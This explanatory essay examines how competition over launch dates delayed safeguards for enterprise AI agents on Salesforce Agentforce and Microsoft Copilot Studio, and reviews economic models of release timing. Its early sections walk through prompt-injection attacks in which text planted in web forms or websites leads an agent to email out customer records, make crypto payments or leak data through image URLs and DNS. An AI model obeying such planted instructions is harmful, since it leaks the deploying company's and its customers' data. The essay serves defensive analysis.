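# How competition over release dates affects the safeguards of enterprise AI agents

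## What enterprise agents do and which safeguards they need

An enterprise agent is an AI system that carries out business tasks by reading company data and calling tools, with little or no human input per step. A tool is any function in other software that the agent can trigger, such as searching a database or sending an email. Companies can build and run agents on a vendor's agent platform, such as Salesforce's Agentforce or Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Releases of agent products surged in late 2024 and 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but adds that such figures are prone to hype.

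An enterprise agent is built around a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The platform sends the model a prompt containing the agent's standing instructions, the employee's request and any data the task requires. The model returns more text. If that text is a tool call, the platform runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Because nobody writes out the steps beforehand, an agent can handle requests its builders didn't foresee, but they also can't list in advance everything it might do.

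A safeguard is any measure that limits the harm an agent can do: permissions, approval steps, isolation, testing, monitoring or disclosure. Safeguards act at different points in a job, and handling a single sales enquiry involves most of them.

### A sales enquiry, from web form to email

Suppose a company sells refrigeration equipment to supermarkets, and more people fill in the "contact sales" form on its website than its sales team can answer. This is a common problem. Salesforce says its own staff left 100 million sales leads unanswered over 25 years, and it now has an agent follow up on every lead.

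Salesforce customers can use a standard feature, Web-to-Lead, to build forms that ask for a name, an email address and a few lines of free text. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* mentions conference attendees as typical users of such forms. The company doesn't know who is filling in the form, and that person can write anything in the free-text box, including a request that the reply list the company's largest customers. A salesperson would ignore this request, but an AI agent might follow it. Software can cap the input's length or screen it for suspicious phrases, which stops clumsy attempts. But an attacker can reword a request endlessly, so *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on lists of banned phrases.

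The form then becomes a record in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where it keeps its contacts, accounts and deals. The stranger's words are now stored next to employees' notes, and the record may not show which is which. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes an Agentforce flaw, since patched, in which an agent could treat text from a public form as trusted instructions. To guard against this, the text needs a label of origin that stays with it, so that the platform can mark it as an outsider's when it reaches the model. Such marking doesn't rule out attacks, but David C notes that Microsoft has found it makes them harder.

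Next, an employee asks the agent to review the new enquiry and reply to it. This is a reasonable request. In the attack that The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) describes, the employee only made a standard query about incoming leads. Some agents start automatically when a new record or email arrives. The platform copies the record into the prompt, including the line the stranger added, and the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text that someone has placed in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. The safeguard at this step is the model's own resistance to such text, which depends on how its developer trained and tested it.

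To write a useful reply, the agent looks up other records, perhaps past dealings with the same supermarket or the price of a similar order. If its permissions cover the whole database, an injected instruction can reach all of it. Poireault (2026) reports on such an attack, built by researchers at the security company Zenity, in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. The injected text asked for company names and deal sizes, but the researchers pointed out that it could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach. Security engineers address this with least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Salesforce recommends the same to customers in *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents*. The refrigeration company's agent needs the enquiry and the price list, but probably not every other customer's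 contract.

Finally, the agent sends an email. If the injected instruction worked, the email contains the customer list. Sending data out of an organisation to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. A common precaution is to let an agent email only approved addresses, but this fails if the company approves the address on the enquiry, because the attacker supplied it.

Human approval, where the agent stops until a person confirms an action, would work better. On 1 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) still listed a version for Copilot Studio as in development. The person building the agent marks a tool as needing approval, and each call to that tool then pauses and shows what the agent is about to do. A reviewer can approve the call, deny it, or approve such calls for the rest of the session. The pause doesn't depend on the agent's instructions, so an injected line can't make the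 agent skip it. However, the safeguard only works if the reviewer reads each request, which no longer happens once they approve such calls for the whole session.

Data can also leave by routes that email approval doesn't cover. If an agent's answer contains an image stored on an outside server, the employee's browser fetches the image and sends that server any data the agent wrote into the image's web address. Zenity's researchers used the domain name system, the internet's address book, where just looking up a name can pass information to whoever runs that name. Isolation blocks such routes by running the agent where it can connect only to approved outside destinations. The list of approved destinations has to be kept up to date. In the attack The Hacker News describes, one approved domain had expired and was on sale for $5.

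Monitoring can catch problems that the other safeguards miss. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output and every tool call, because attackers usually need several tries and failed calls can reveal them early. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also recommends watching for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keeping audit logs for later investigation.

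### Why models follow instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. Badly built sites pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into a query, so a visitor could type SQL and run commands. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database can never execute the text as a command.

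Language models have no equivalent. A model receives the company's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's message as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Developers can put markers around the stranger's message and train the model to give it less weight, but the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the message. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher privileges.

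The software developer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users coax a model into saying something its developer forbids. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that people who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as merely embarrassing for the model's developer. In the sales example, the user does nothing wrong, and the company and its customers bear the loss.

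Resistance to injection attacks has improved, but it varies widely between models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security company's test of agents doing office work, found that attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor modelled its attacks on ones that had worked in practice, so these rates don't apply to an average web form. Even a 2.4% success rate is a risk, because a public form lets an attacker try again. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2.4%, this passes one half on the 29th form. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists a given wording once will often resist it again, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Willison makes a similar point about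 filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, a rate that counts as failure in web security.

Attackers have already begun to use indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get visiting agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

### The three conditions for a leak

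If some injections will always get through, safeguards need to limit what they can achieve. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes three conditions that together make a leak possible: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out. The sales agent meets all three because it reads a web form, has access to the CRM system and can send email. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. For example, the agent can't send the stranger the customer list if it has no access to other customers' records, and it never reads the stranger's instruction if its only input is what employees write.

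Each of these fixes also removes something the company wanted. It bought the agent to answer strangers by email, using customer data. David C quotes with approval a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Under that rule, the agent could tell the stranger only what any visitor to the website may know. That is safe and enough for some enquiries, but much less than vendors advertise.

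The three conditions describe only data leaks. An injected instruction can make an agent delete records or make a payment if the agent has a tool for it, even without sensitive data or a channel for sending data out. Protection against misuse of those tools has to come from permissions and human approval.

### Who controls what

Three parties shape the sales agent's behaviour. The model developer trains the model and so determines how readily it follows a stranger's instructions. The platform vendor decides how prompts are put together, which tools are available, what the logs record and whether to offer an approval step. The customer chooses its own agent's data, tools and standing instructions. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own agent platform.

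Salesforce calls its version of this split a shared responsibility model. Under its guidance, the company is responsible for encryption, access controls, threat detection and limits on the topics an agent will discuss. Customers' administrators are responsible for data quality and security, the agent's design and checking users' identities before sensitive actions. The split is partly reasonable, since only the customer knows which of its records are sensitive. But it also lets a vendor supply a safeguard and leave the customer to switch it on, so much depends on the default settings.

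The model developer, the platform and the customer each see only part of the agent. Staufer and colleagues call a deployed enterprise agent a "joint product" of platform and customer, in which the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Many platforms let customers choose among several companies' models, and given the spread in PromptArmor's results, the choice of model could matter more than any other setting. The model developer may see the least. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* lists agreements under which model providers retain no customer data. These agreements protect privacy but leave the developer with little to examine after an attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Trustworthy agents* that a well-trained model remains open to attack through a badly configured harness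 (the software around the model), an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

The parties therefore rely on what the others publish. A system card is a developer's published report on how a model or agent was tested and what was found. If the card covers only the model, the refrigeration company can't learn from it how its own agent, with its own tools, will behave. People who find flaws after release usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately and publish it after the vendor has had time to fix it. Zenity told Salesforce about its attack in June 2026, Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August, and Zenity published on 24 September. The vendor or another authorised body may assign a flaw a CVE, a public identifier for one software vulnerability. A flaw may also receive a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. The Copilot flaw that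 Security Boulevard describes is CVE-2026-21520, with a score of 7.5.

### Lateness and its causes

Vendors often release a product first as a preview for customers to try, and later make it generally available, meaning they sell and support it for ordinary business use. Safeguards go through the same stages, often on a separate schedule. The safeguard delay is the time between the general availability of an agent product and that of a control meant to govern it. If the refrigeration company's agent became generally available in January and the approval step in October, the delay was nine months, during which the email tool ran without that check.

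Launch dates and release notes can largely establish whether each safeguard was late. Establishing whether competition caused the delay is harder, because a long delay looks the same whatever its cause. A vendor may have hurried to beat a rival. It may equally have had no good safeguard to ship, since nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, or have learned which controls customers needed only by watching them use the product. Blaming competition requires evidence that the vendor could have had the safeguard ready and would have waited for it if no rival had been about to launch.

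## When the main vendors launched agents and their controls

Salesforce and Microsoft both announced autonomous agents for business customers in autumn 2024, when the field was already crowded. In October, TechTarget noted that Oracle and Zendesk had also released autonomous agents, and that ServiceNow and Google let customers build their own. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 prominent agent products, 13 of them enterprise platforms. Twenty-four of the 30 had come out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

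Vendors tend to promote announcements, previews and general availability all as launches, though these can be months apart. The delays below start at general availability.

### Salesforce and Microsoft in autumn 2024

Salesforce unveiled Agentforce on 12 September 2024, shortly before Dreamforce, its annual customer conference (Salesforce, 2024). Marc Benioff, the chief executive, set a goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025. The company made the product generally available on 29 October, 47 days after unveiling it (Salesforce, 2024). Some customers had tried it earlier, including the publisher Wiley, which ran a pilot during the back-to-school season.

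Salesforce put a ready-made customer service agent on sale that day, which it said a company could set up in minutes. It also began selling Agent Builder, which lets customers write instructions for an agent in plain language and choose the actions it may take. A change in a database could start these agents without a request from a person. Salesforce announced Agentforce 2.0 seven weeks later, on 17 December.

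Microsoft's rollout began earlier and finished later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings autonomous agents to Dynamics 365 and Copilot Studio* (2024), the company opened a private preview of autonomous agents in Copilot Studio at its Build developer conference in May 2024. Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reported that on 16 September Microsoft made generally available simpler agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and place inside Microsoft 365, its office software. At that stage, a Copilot Studio agent acted only when a user asked it something. Microsoft says the autonomous version can respond to an event such as a new document or an incoming email.

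On 21 October, Microsoft's *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before* announced that the autonomous version would enter public preview the following month. It also introduced ten ready-made agents for Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales, service, finance and supply chains. *Microsoft's Autonomous Agents Are Now Available In Public Preview* (Mitchell, 2024) reported on 19 November that the preview had opened at Ignite, Microsoft's autumn conference. General availability followed on 24 March 2025, according to a Microsoft customer notice reproduced in cloudscout.one's *MC1037716* (2025). By then, Microsoft's autonomous agents had spent ten months in preview, and Agentforce had been on sale for nearly five months.

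### How long the controls took

Three kinds of control matter most for the launch history. An action log records what an agent did. An agent identity gives each agent its own entry in the company's directory, so administrators can tell it apart from employees and limit its access separately. A console or inventory shows administrators which agents exist and how they are behaving. For Copilot Studio, the table also lists human approval and restrictions on outside connections, which would limit the damage from a successful prompt injection.

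| Agent product | Control | Control generally available | Safeguard delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce (29 October 2024) | Action log (Audit Trail) | With the product | None |
| Agentforce | Detailed session tracing | Planned for August 2025 | 9–10 months, if on schedule |
| Agentforce | Console (Command Center) | Planned for August 2025 | 9–10 months, if on schedule |
| Copilot Studio autonomous agents (24 March 2025) | Action log (Activity tab) | With the product | None |
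| Copilot Studio autonomous agents | Agent identities (Entra Agent ID) | April 2026 | 12–13 months |
| Copilot Studio autonomous agents | Inventory and console (Agent 365) | 1 May 2026 | 13 months |
| Copilot Studio autonomous agents | Restrictions on outside connections | 1 May 2026 | 13 months |
| Copilot Studio autonomous agents | Human approval set per tool | In development on 1 September 2026 | More than 17 months |

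Salesforce and Microsoft both shipped logs with their agent products. Salesforce's launch announcement described an Audit Trail for tracking what agents did and produced. Microsoft promised in *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025) that customers could see every action in an Activity tab.

Eight months after the Agentforce launch, Salesforce described its market quite differently. When it announced Agentforce 3 on 23 June 2025, it said that teams "can't see what agents are doing" and that agent platforms had lacked the necessary governance and observability "until now" (Salesforce, 2025). This is compatible with its earlier statement, since a log lets an administrator look up what happened, while Salesforce promised that Command Center would provide live error rates, alerts and a view across all of a company's agents. Salesforce had a reason to play up the gap because it was selling a new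 product, but the criticism also covered its own platform, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing. By Salesforce's count, 8,000 customers had signed up to deploy Agentforce in the preceding six months, before Command Center was available.

The delays for session tracing and Command Center are the ones Salesforce planned. Salesforce warned in the announcement that unreleased features might arrive late or not at all, so the actual delays may have been longer.

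Microsoft's agent identities are harder to date fairly because the first preview did little. Microsoft (2025) introduced Entra Agent ID at Build in May 2025, about two months after autonomous agents became generally available. Agents built in Copilot Studio would now automatically receive an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access. However, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches Agent Management in the Entra Admin Center*, written for Microsoft 365 administrators, reported that agents now appeared in the admin centre but that "not much else happens". Microsoft later widened the preview, and Kobie's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features* described Agent ID as handling authentication and least-privilege access.

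Microsoft lists the Agent ID platform as generally available from April 2026. Its documentation for that release includes a template for blocking high-risk agents and a guide to moving Copilot Studio agents onto Agent ID. The guide suggests that some agents still lacked the new identities a year after Microsoft began selling autonomous agents.

The Agent 365 console followed a similar path. Microsoft announced it at Ignite in November 2025, with Agent ID as a central part, according to The Letter Two's *Microsoft Adds Entra Agent ID to Agent 365* (2025). Customers could try it through an early-access programme until it became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement*. Network controls that let customers restrict Copilot Studio agents to approved web destinations became generally available the same day. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month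 unless bought as part of a larger bundle, and companies that don't pay for it still don't have the console.

Human approval has the longest delay in the table, although Copilot Studio had a similar feature from the start. In March 2025 Microsoft said its agents could ask for confirmation "when needed" before taking an action. The model decides when to ask, whereas the version still in development in September 2026 lets the customer decide.

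Measuring from the release of simpler agents on 16 September 2024, instead of from March 2025, would add about six months to every delay for Microsoft's later controls. March 2025 is the better starting point for enterprise agents because the earlier ones ran only when a person made a request. Counting previews as delivery would make Microsoft look much quicker, but it would treat unfinished controls as finished.

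Technical difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Salesforce's audit trail was a familiar kind of log, included in a security layer that also handled data retention and toxicity checks, whereas Microsoft had to design new identity types and ways for agents to sign in. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the inventory, because listing the agents that customers build on Microsoft's own platform needs no research breakthrough, and the Entra admin centre was already doing it in May 2025. Agent 365 does far more, including finding agents from other companies and on employees' computers, so its full 13 months can't count as a delay in producing a simple list.

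Microsoft's account of the risk changed over this period. In October 2024 it told customers that administrators could "apply a comprehensive set of features to govern" agents built in Copilot Studio. When it released Agent 365, it warned that agents often operated outside the view and control of the people responsible for risk. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents built in simple tools, often without central oversight. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, so its description of the problem deserves some caution.

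Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by 17 November 2026. That total shows how much there is to govern, but not how many agents were running unlisted before May. Some controls were still unfinished, including a continuously updated view of each agent's risk, which was only then entering preview, almost 20 months after autonomous agents became generally available.

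### Agents from ServiceNow, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic

The table covers only Salesforce and Microsoft, so it doesn't show how quickly other vendors supplied controls for their own agents. Many customers also need controls that work across vendors. Microsoft gives the example of a company whose sales team builds agents in Agentforce while its developers use Amazon Bedrock. If each platform keeps its own record of its agents, security staff have to check each record separately.

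Controls that span vendors have come later than controls for a single platform. On 1 May 2026, Microsoft began a public preview that copies lists of agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud into Agent 365. At Ignite that November, it announced Entra identities for agents from more platforms, including Amazon's AgentCore, Google's Vertex AI, ServiceNow, OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and Agentforce. It expected to complete the rollout in December 2026, still as a preview.

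For Salesforce customers, this means a wait of more than two years after general availability before they can manage their Agentforce agents in Entra alongside Microsoft's. Agentforce agents have worked within Salesforce's own security model from the start, so they had access controls during the wait. Neither vendor could have supplied the Entra integration alone, and each had some reason to prefer that customers keep all their agents on its own platform.

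These rivals also increasingly connect their products. On 2 December 2026 Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, which lets people use Salesforce data and OpenAI's agents through ChatGPT. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Salesforce had already built similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. A Salesforce executive said that a company's existing permissions and controls "carry through" to these integrations. If so, ChatGPTforce had those controls at launch.

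### Launches days apart

Salesforce and Microsoft announced and released their agents in close succession in late 2024. Salesforce unveiled Agentforce on 12 September, and Microsoft presented its simpler agents on 16 September. Microsoft announced a public preview of autonomous agents on 21 October, and Agentforce became generally available on 29 October. Microsoft's preview opened in November, and Agentforce 2.0 followed in December.

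Some journalists saw the launches as a direct contest between the two companies. The Letter Two's *Microsoft to Launch AI Agents in Copilot Studio Public Preview Next Month* (2024) described Microsoft in its headline as "Firing Back at Salesforce". Microsoft's own announcement doesn't mention Salesforce. But both of Salesforce's autumn announcements called copilots "now-outdated", and Copilot is Microsoft's brand name. Benioff added that "others require you to DIY your AI", meaning customers had to assemble it themselves.

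Salesforce clearly had rivals in mind when it wrote its marketing, but that doesn't show they influenced its engineering schedule. A company can plan a release a year ahead and add criticism of a competitor to its marketing the week before.

The conference calendar explains much of the clustering. Microsoft introduced its autonomous agents at Build 2024, opened them to the public at Ignite 2024, and introduced Agent ID at Build 2025. Agent 365 first appeared at Ignite 2025 (Microsoft, 2026). Dreamforce also falls in the autumn, and companies with conferences in the same season will make announcements within weeks of each other even if they ignore each other. A conference can still put pressure on safeguards, because it gives a product team a date that is awkward to miss. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Public Preview of AI Agents in Copilot Studio* (2024) shows Microsoft tying its preview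 to Ignite a month in advance. But a company without rivals would face that pressure too.

The timing of Microsoft's releases is evidence against a simple race with Salesforce. Microsoft had autonomous agents in private preview four months before Salesforce unveiled Agentforce, so it can't have started building them in response to that announcement. It then kept them in preview for nearly five months while Agentforce was on sale, and released them in March, between its conferences. A company determined to match its rival's date would probably have moved faster. However, a public preview lets a vendor show customers that it has a competing product, which may have made the formal release less urgent.

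### Agent sales as a measure of success

Salesforce's results show how much weight the company puts on selling agents. *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders* (Jadeja, 2026) reports that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, rose 240% to more than $1.5 billion in the second quarter of the company's 2027 financial year. That is about 3% of Salesforce's total annual revenue, estimated from the $11.63 billion it took in the following quarter. But total revenue grew by only 13% over the year, so agents account for a larger share of the company's growth than of its revenue.

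On the earnings call of 2 December 2026, Benioff told analysts of "incredible acceleration in adoption and consumption of our AI products". Salesforce also said its agents and AI features had handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Salesforce's shares still fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, which Wheatley attributes to a weak forecast for the next quarter.

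In the same results, Salesforce stopped publishing a separate figure for Agentforce and folded it into a larger business segment, so investors can no longer see directly whether agent sales are speeding up or slowing down. It is also hard to compare Agentforce with rival products. According to Jadeja, Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, but that figure covers a broader product, and ServiceNow doesn't report AI revenue separately either.

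These figures establish a motive for releasing agents early, but they date from two years after the first launches. Benioff's goal of one billion agents, announced with Agentforce, is better evidence of the company's aims in 2024. Still, a desire for early revenue doesn't establish pressure from competitors, because a vendor with no rivals would also want to be paid sooner.

The same motive can produce safeguards. Salesforce said the "real blocker" to wider use was that customers couldn't see what their agents were doing or improve them fast enough, and it presented Agentforce 3 as the answer. Microsoft charges for Agent 365, so both companies had a commercial reason to finish these controls, but that reason was weaker before customers had enough agents to worry about.

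Announcements, headlines and earnings calls don't reveal whether competition drove internal decisions, such as a decision to ship without agent identities because a competitor was already selling. The dates do show how long Microsoft would have had to hold back its autonomous agents to release them with Agent ID. Waiting for the first preview would have delayed their release by about two months, to May 2025. If Microsoft had waited for the finished version, the agents would have gone on sale in April 2026, about 17 months after Agentforce.

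## Why a vendor gains by releasing before its safeguards are finished

A vendor that delays a product's release to keep testing it finds more flaws but earns nothing from it in the meantime. Engineers and economists studied this trade-off decades before anyone sold enterprise agents. Their models help distinguish the flaws a vendor would ship even without competition from the extra ones it ships because of a rival.

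### When to stop testing

*Optimum release time for software systems based on reliability and cost criteria* (Okumoto and Goel, 1980) works out when a vendor should stop testing and release. Suppose a product contains *a* flaws, and testers find roughly a fixed share *b* of the remaining ones each week, so they find fewer as testing goes on. After *T* weeks they have found a(1 − e⁻ᵇᵀ) flaws and ae⁻ᵇᵀ remain, where e is about 2.718.

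Fixing a flaw costs c₁ before release and c₂ after it. The later fix costs more because the vendor must also deal with the customers it affected. Each week of delay costs c₃. If the vendor eventually fixes every flaw, its total cost is:

C(T) = c₁a(1 − e⁻ᵇᵀ) + c₂ae⁻ᵇᵀ + c₃T

Another week of testing costs c₃ and saves c₂ − c₁ for each flaw found that week. At time *T* testers are finding abe⁻ᵇᵀ flaws a week, so the saving shrinks as testing goes on. The vendor should release when the saving has fallen to the cost of the delay, that is, when abe⁻ᵇᵀ(c₂ − c₁) = c₃. Solving for *T* gives the best release time:

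T* = (1/b) ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃]

The product then ships with c₃/[b(c₂ − c₁)] flaws. This number doesn't depend on *a*, so a product that starts with more flaws needs longer testing but ships with the same number. If the first week of testing would cost more than it saves, the vendor should release at once.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical product that starts with 100 flaws. Testers find about 5% of the remaining flaws each week (b = 0.05).

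| Case | Weekly cost of delay (c₃) | Extra cost of a late fix (c₂ − c₁) | Best release | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, vendor pays for late fixes | 10 | 20 | 46 weeks | 10 |
| No rival, customers bear part of the cost | 10 | 10 | 32 weeks | 20 |
| Rival, vendor pays for late fixes | 40 | 20 | 18 weeks | 40 |
| Rival, customers bear part of the cost | 40 | 10 | 4.5 weeks | 80 |

A rival raises the cost of delay because a company that wants a sales agent may sign with the competitor and stay there, rather than wait and buy from the vendor later. In the example, adding a rival quadruples both c₃ and the number of flaws left. Halving the vendor's extra cost of a late fix doubles that number again.

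Even the vendor with no rival and full responsibility for late fixes ships an agent with 10 flaws. Finding a flaw in a newly launched agent is therefore weak evidence that its vendor was racing a rival. Competition accounts only for the flaws beyond those the vendor would have shipped without a rival, and outsiders rarely know how many that would have been.

Many of the safeguards that arrived late on agent platforms were features, such as an approval step, that a vendor knows it hasn't built without needing tests to find out. This makes the calculation simpler. If the approval step needs another year, waiting costs 52 × 10 = 520 in the example, or 2,080 with a rival, and the vendor launches without the step if it expects its absence to cost less than that. The vendor could also avoid the choice by launching a narrower product, such as an agent that drafts emails but can't send them until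 the approval step is ready. The formula leaves out this option because it assumes the whole product is released on one date.

### What rivals and customers do to the costs

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) explained why delay can be so expensive in software. A program is often worth more when more people use it, costs a lot to write but little to copy, and is hard to leave once a company depends on it. Together these features favour one dominant firm, so early market share is very valuable. Microsoft had a reputation for shipping products quickly and not getting them right until the third version. Anderson thought this practice made sense in many such markets, though cynics blamed Bill Gates personally for it.

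A company that switches to another agent platform may have to rebuild its agents' instructions, tools and permissions, which makes early customers valuable to a vendor. But many companies use agents from several vendors, so a vendor that releases later can still win customers.

Anderson's account also covers the cost of late fixes. Platform owners need developers to build on their products, and strict security makes that harder, so they have a reason to leave it out and let users carry the burden. The vendor of a tool that promises a working agent in minutes has the same incentive, because every permission the builder must set makes setup slower.

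Buyers can reward the more careful vendor only if they can tell which one it is. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a vendor that spends six more months on safeguards can't charge extra for them if its agent looks the same as a rival's in a demonstration.

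Better-informed buyers would help, but perhaps not enough. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2026) models two firms with some customers, such as corporate IT departments, who can observe each firm's security. Hackers in the model prefer large targets, so when a firm gains customers by cutting its price, its product becomes riskier to use. This makes price cuts less effective and keeps prices up. Better security removes this obstacle to price cuts, so the firms compete harder on price and earn less. As a result, firms that charge for their product always invest too little in security, and sometimes less than a monopolist would. The shortfall is worst when a breach does customers the most harm.

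Being able to patch software cheaply after release gives a vendor another reason to release early. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers need it. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) showed that this gives a vendor with a larger market reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch afterwards. They also found that a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, probably because customers benefit from having the software sooner and the monopolist collects only part of that benefit.

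A working-paper version, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), adds a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product then always enters earlier than a monopolist would, which is the most direct theoretical support for the idea that competition brings releases forward. That firm's product has more bugs at first, but the firm invests more in patching and customers get greater value overall, so an earlier release isn't necessarily worse for them. This is less reassuring for agents that leak data, because a patch can't recall a leaked customer list, and many of the people on that list never chose the product.

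Vendors run most agent platforms as cloud services, where they can update the software themselves instead of waiting for each customer to install a patch. In *Patching the Cloud*, Choudhary and Zhang (2015) modeled cloud vendors and vendors whose customers run the software themselves. They found that the cloud vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them, and that it still earns a larger profit. Under the simple formula, the cloud vendor should release later, because it operates the software and so pays for more of the trouble that flaws cause, which raises c₂. Making vendors pay more for flaws may therefore not slow their launches if they also change how they sell software.

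### When rivals respond to each other

In Okumoto and Goel's formula, the cost of delay is fixed, but in a race each competitor's haste can raise that cost for the others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) for teams trying to build the first transformative AI, though they say the model also applies to other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

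Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

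Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times its enmity. But the cut also makes the team more likely to fail in races it would have won anyway, which costs it the same tiny amount times 1/n. The gain and loss balance when:

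s = µ/(enmity × n)

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever the formula gives 1 or more. With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because capability then matters more relative to cutting corners.

In the two-team example, disaster is more likely when the teams know more about capabilities. The chance is one half if neither team knows its own capability, and two thirds whether each team knows only its own or both are public. When everything is public, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it, so it cuts more when the runner-up is close behind. However, a later response, *Information in risky technology races*, finds that public knowledge of capabilities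 seems beneficial at early, uncertain stages. It also warns against relying heavily on any single model, including its own.

The assumption that one vendor wins everything fits enterprise agents poorly. Salesforce began selling autonomous agents five months before Microsoft, and both now have large businesses. Cutting a safeguard is still most tempting when it saves the most time. Microsoft released its log on time and its agent identities late, which fits this pattern, but a vendor with no rivals would also have finished the log first because it was the easier control.

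### Competition after release

Empirical studies of competition and security have mostly looked at patches. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared how long vendors took to release fixes for flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. Both direct rivals and vendors in other markets with the same flaw affected how long a vendor took.

An earlier conference paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated these effects. Vendors released patches 52 days sooner on average because customers could punish the slower of two competitors. They also released patches about 24 days sooner because another vendor's patch could reveal a shared flaw to attackers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that public disclosure speeds up patches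 too.

Web browsers provide evidence in the other direction. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined browser patches from 2009 to 2018 and found that vendors could respond faster in a more concentrated market, though the benefit weakened when one vendor became too dominant. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so products that companies pay for are a more natural comparison for enterprise agents. de Cornière and Taylor call the evidence on market structure and security scant and mixed.

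A vendor that rushes its launch may also patch faster. In the 2003 model with two firms, the same competitor releases sooner and invests more in patching, because both please customers. Competition could likewise leave more controls missing from an agent platform at launch but shorten the wait for them. The safeguard delay measures only that wait, so it doesn't by itself show whether a launch was rushed. A short delay can follow a rushed launch, and a long one may occur because a vendor without competitors has less reason to finish the missing controls quickly.

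### Whether waiting would reduce prompt injection

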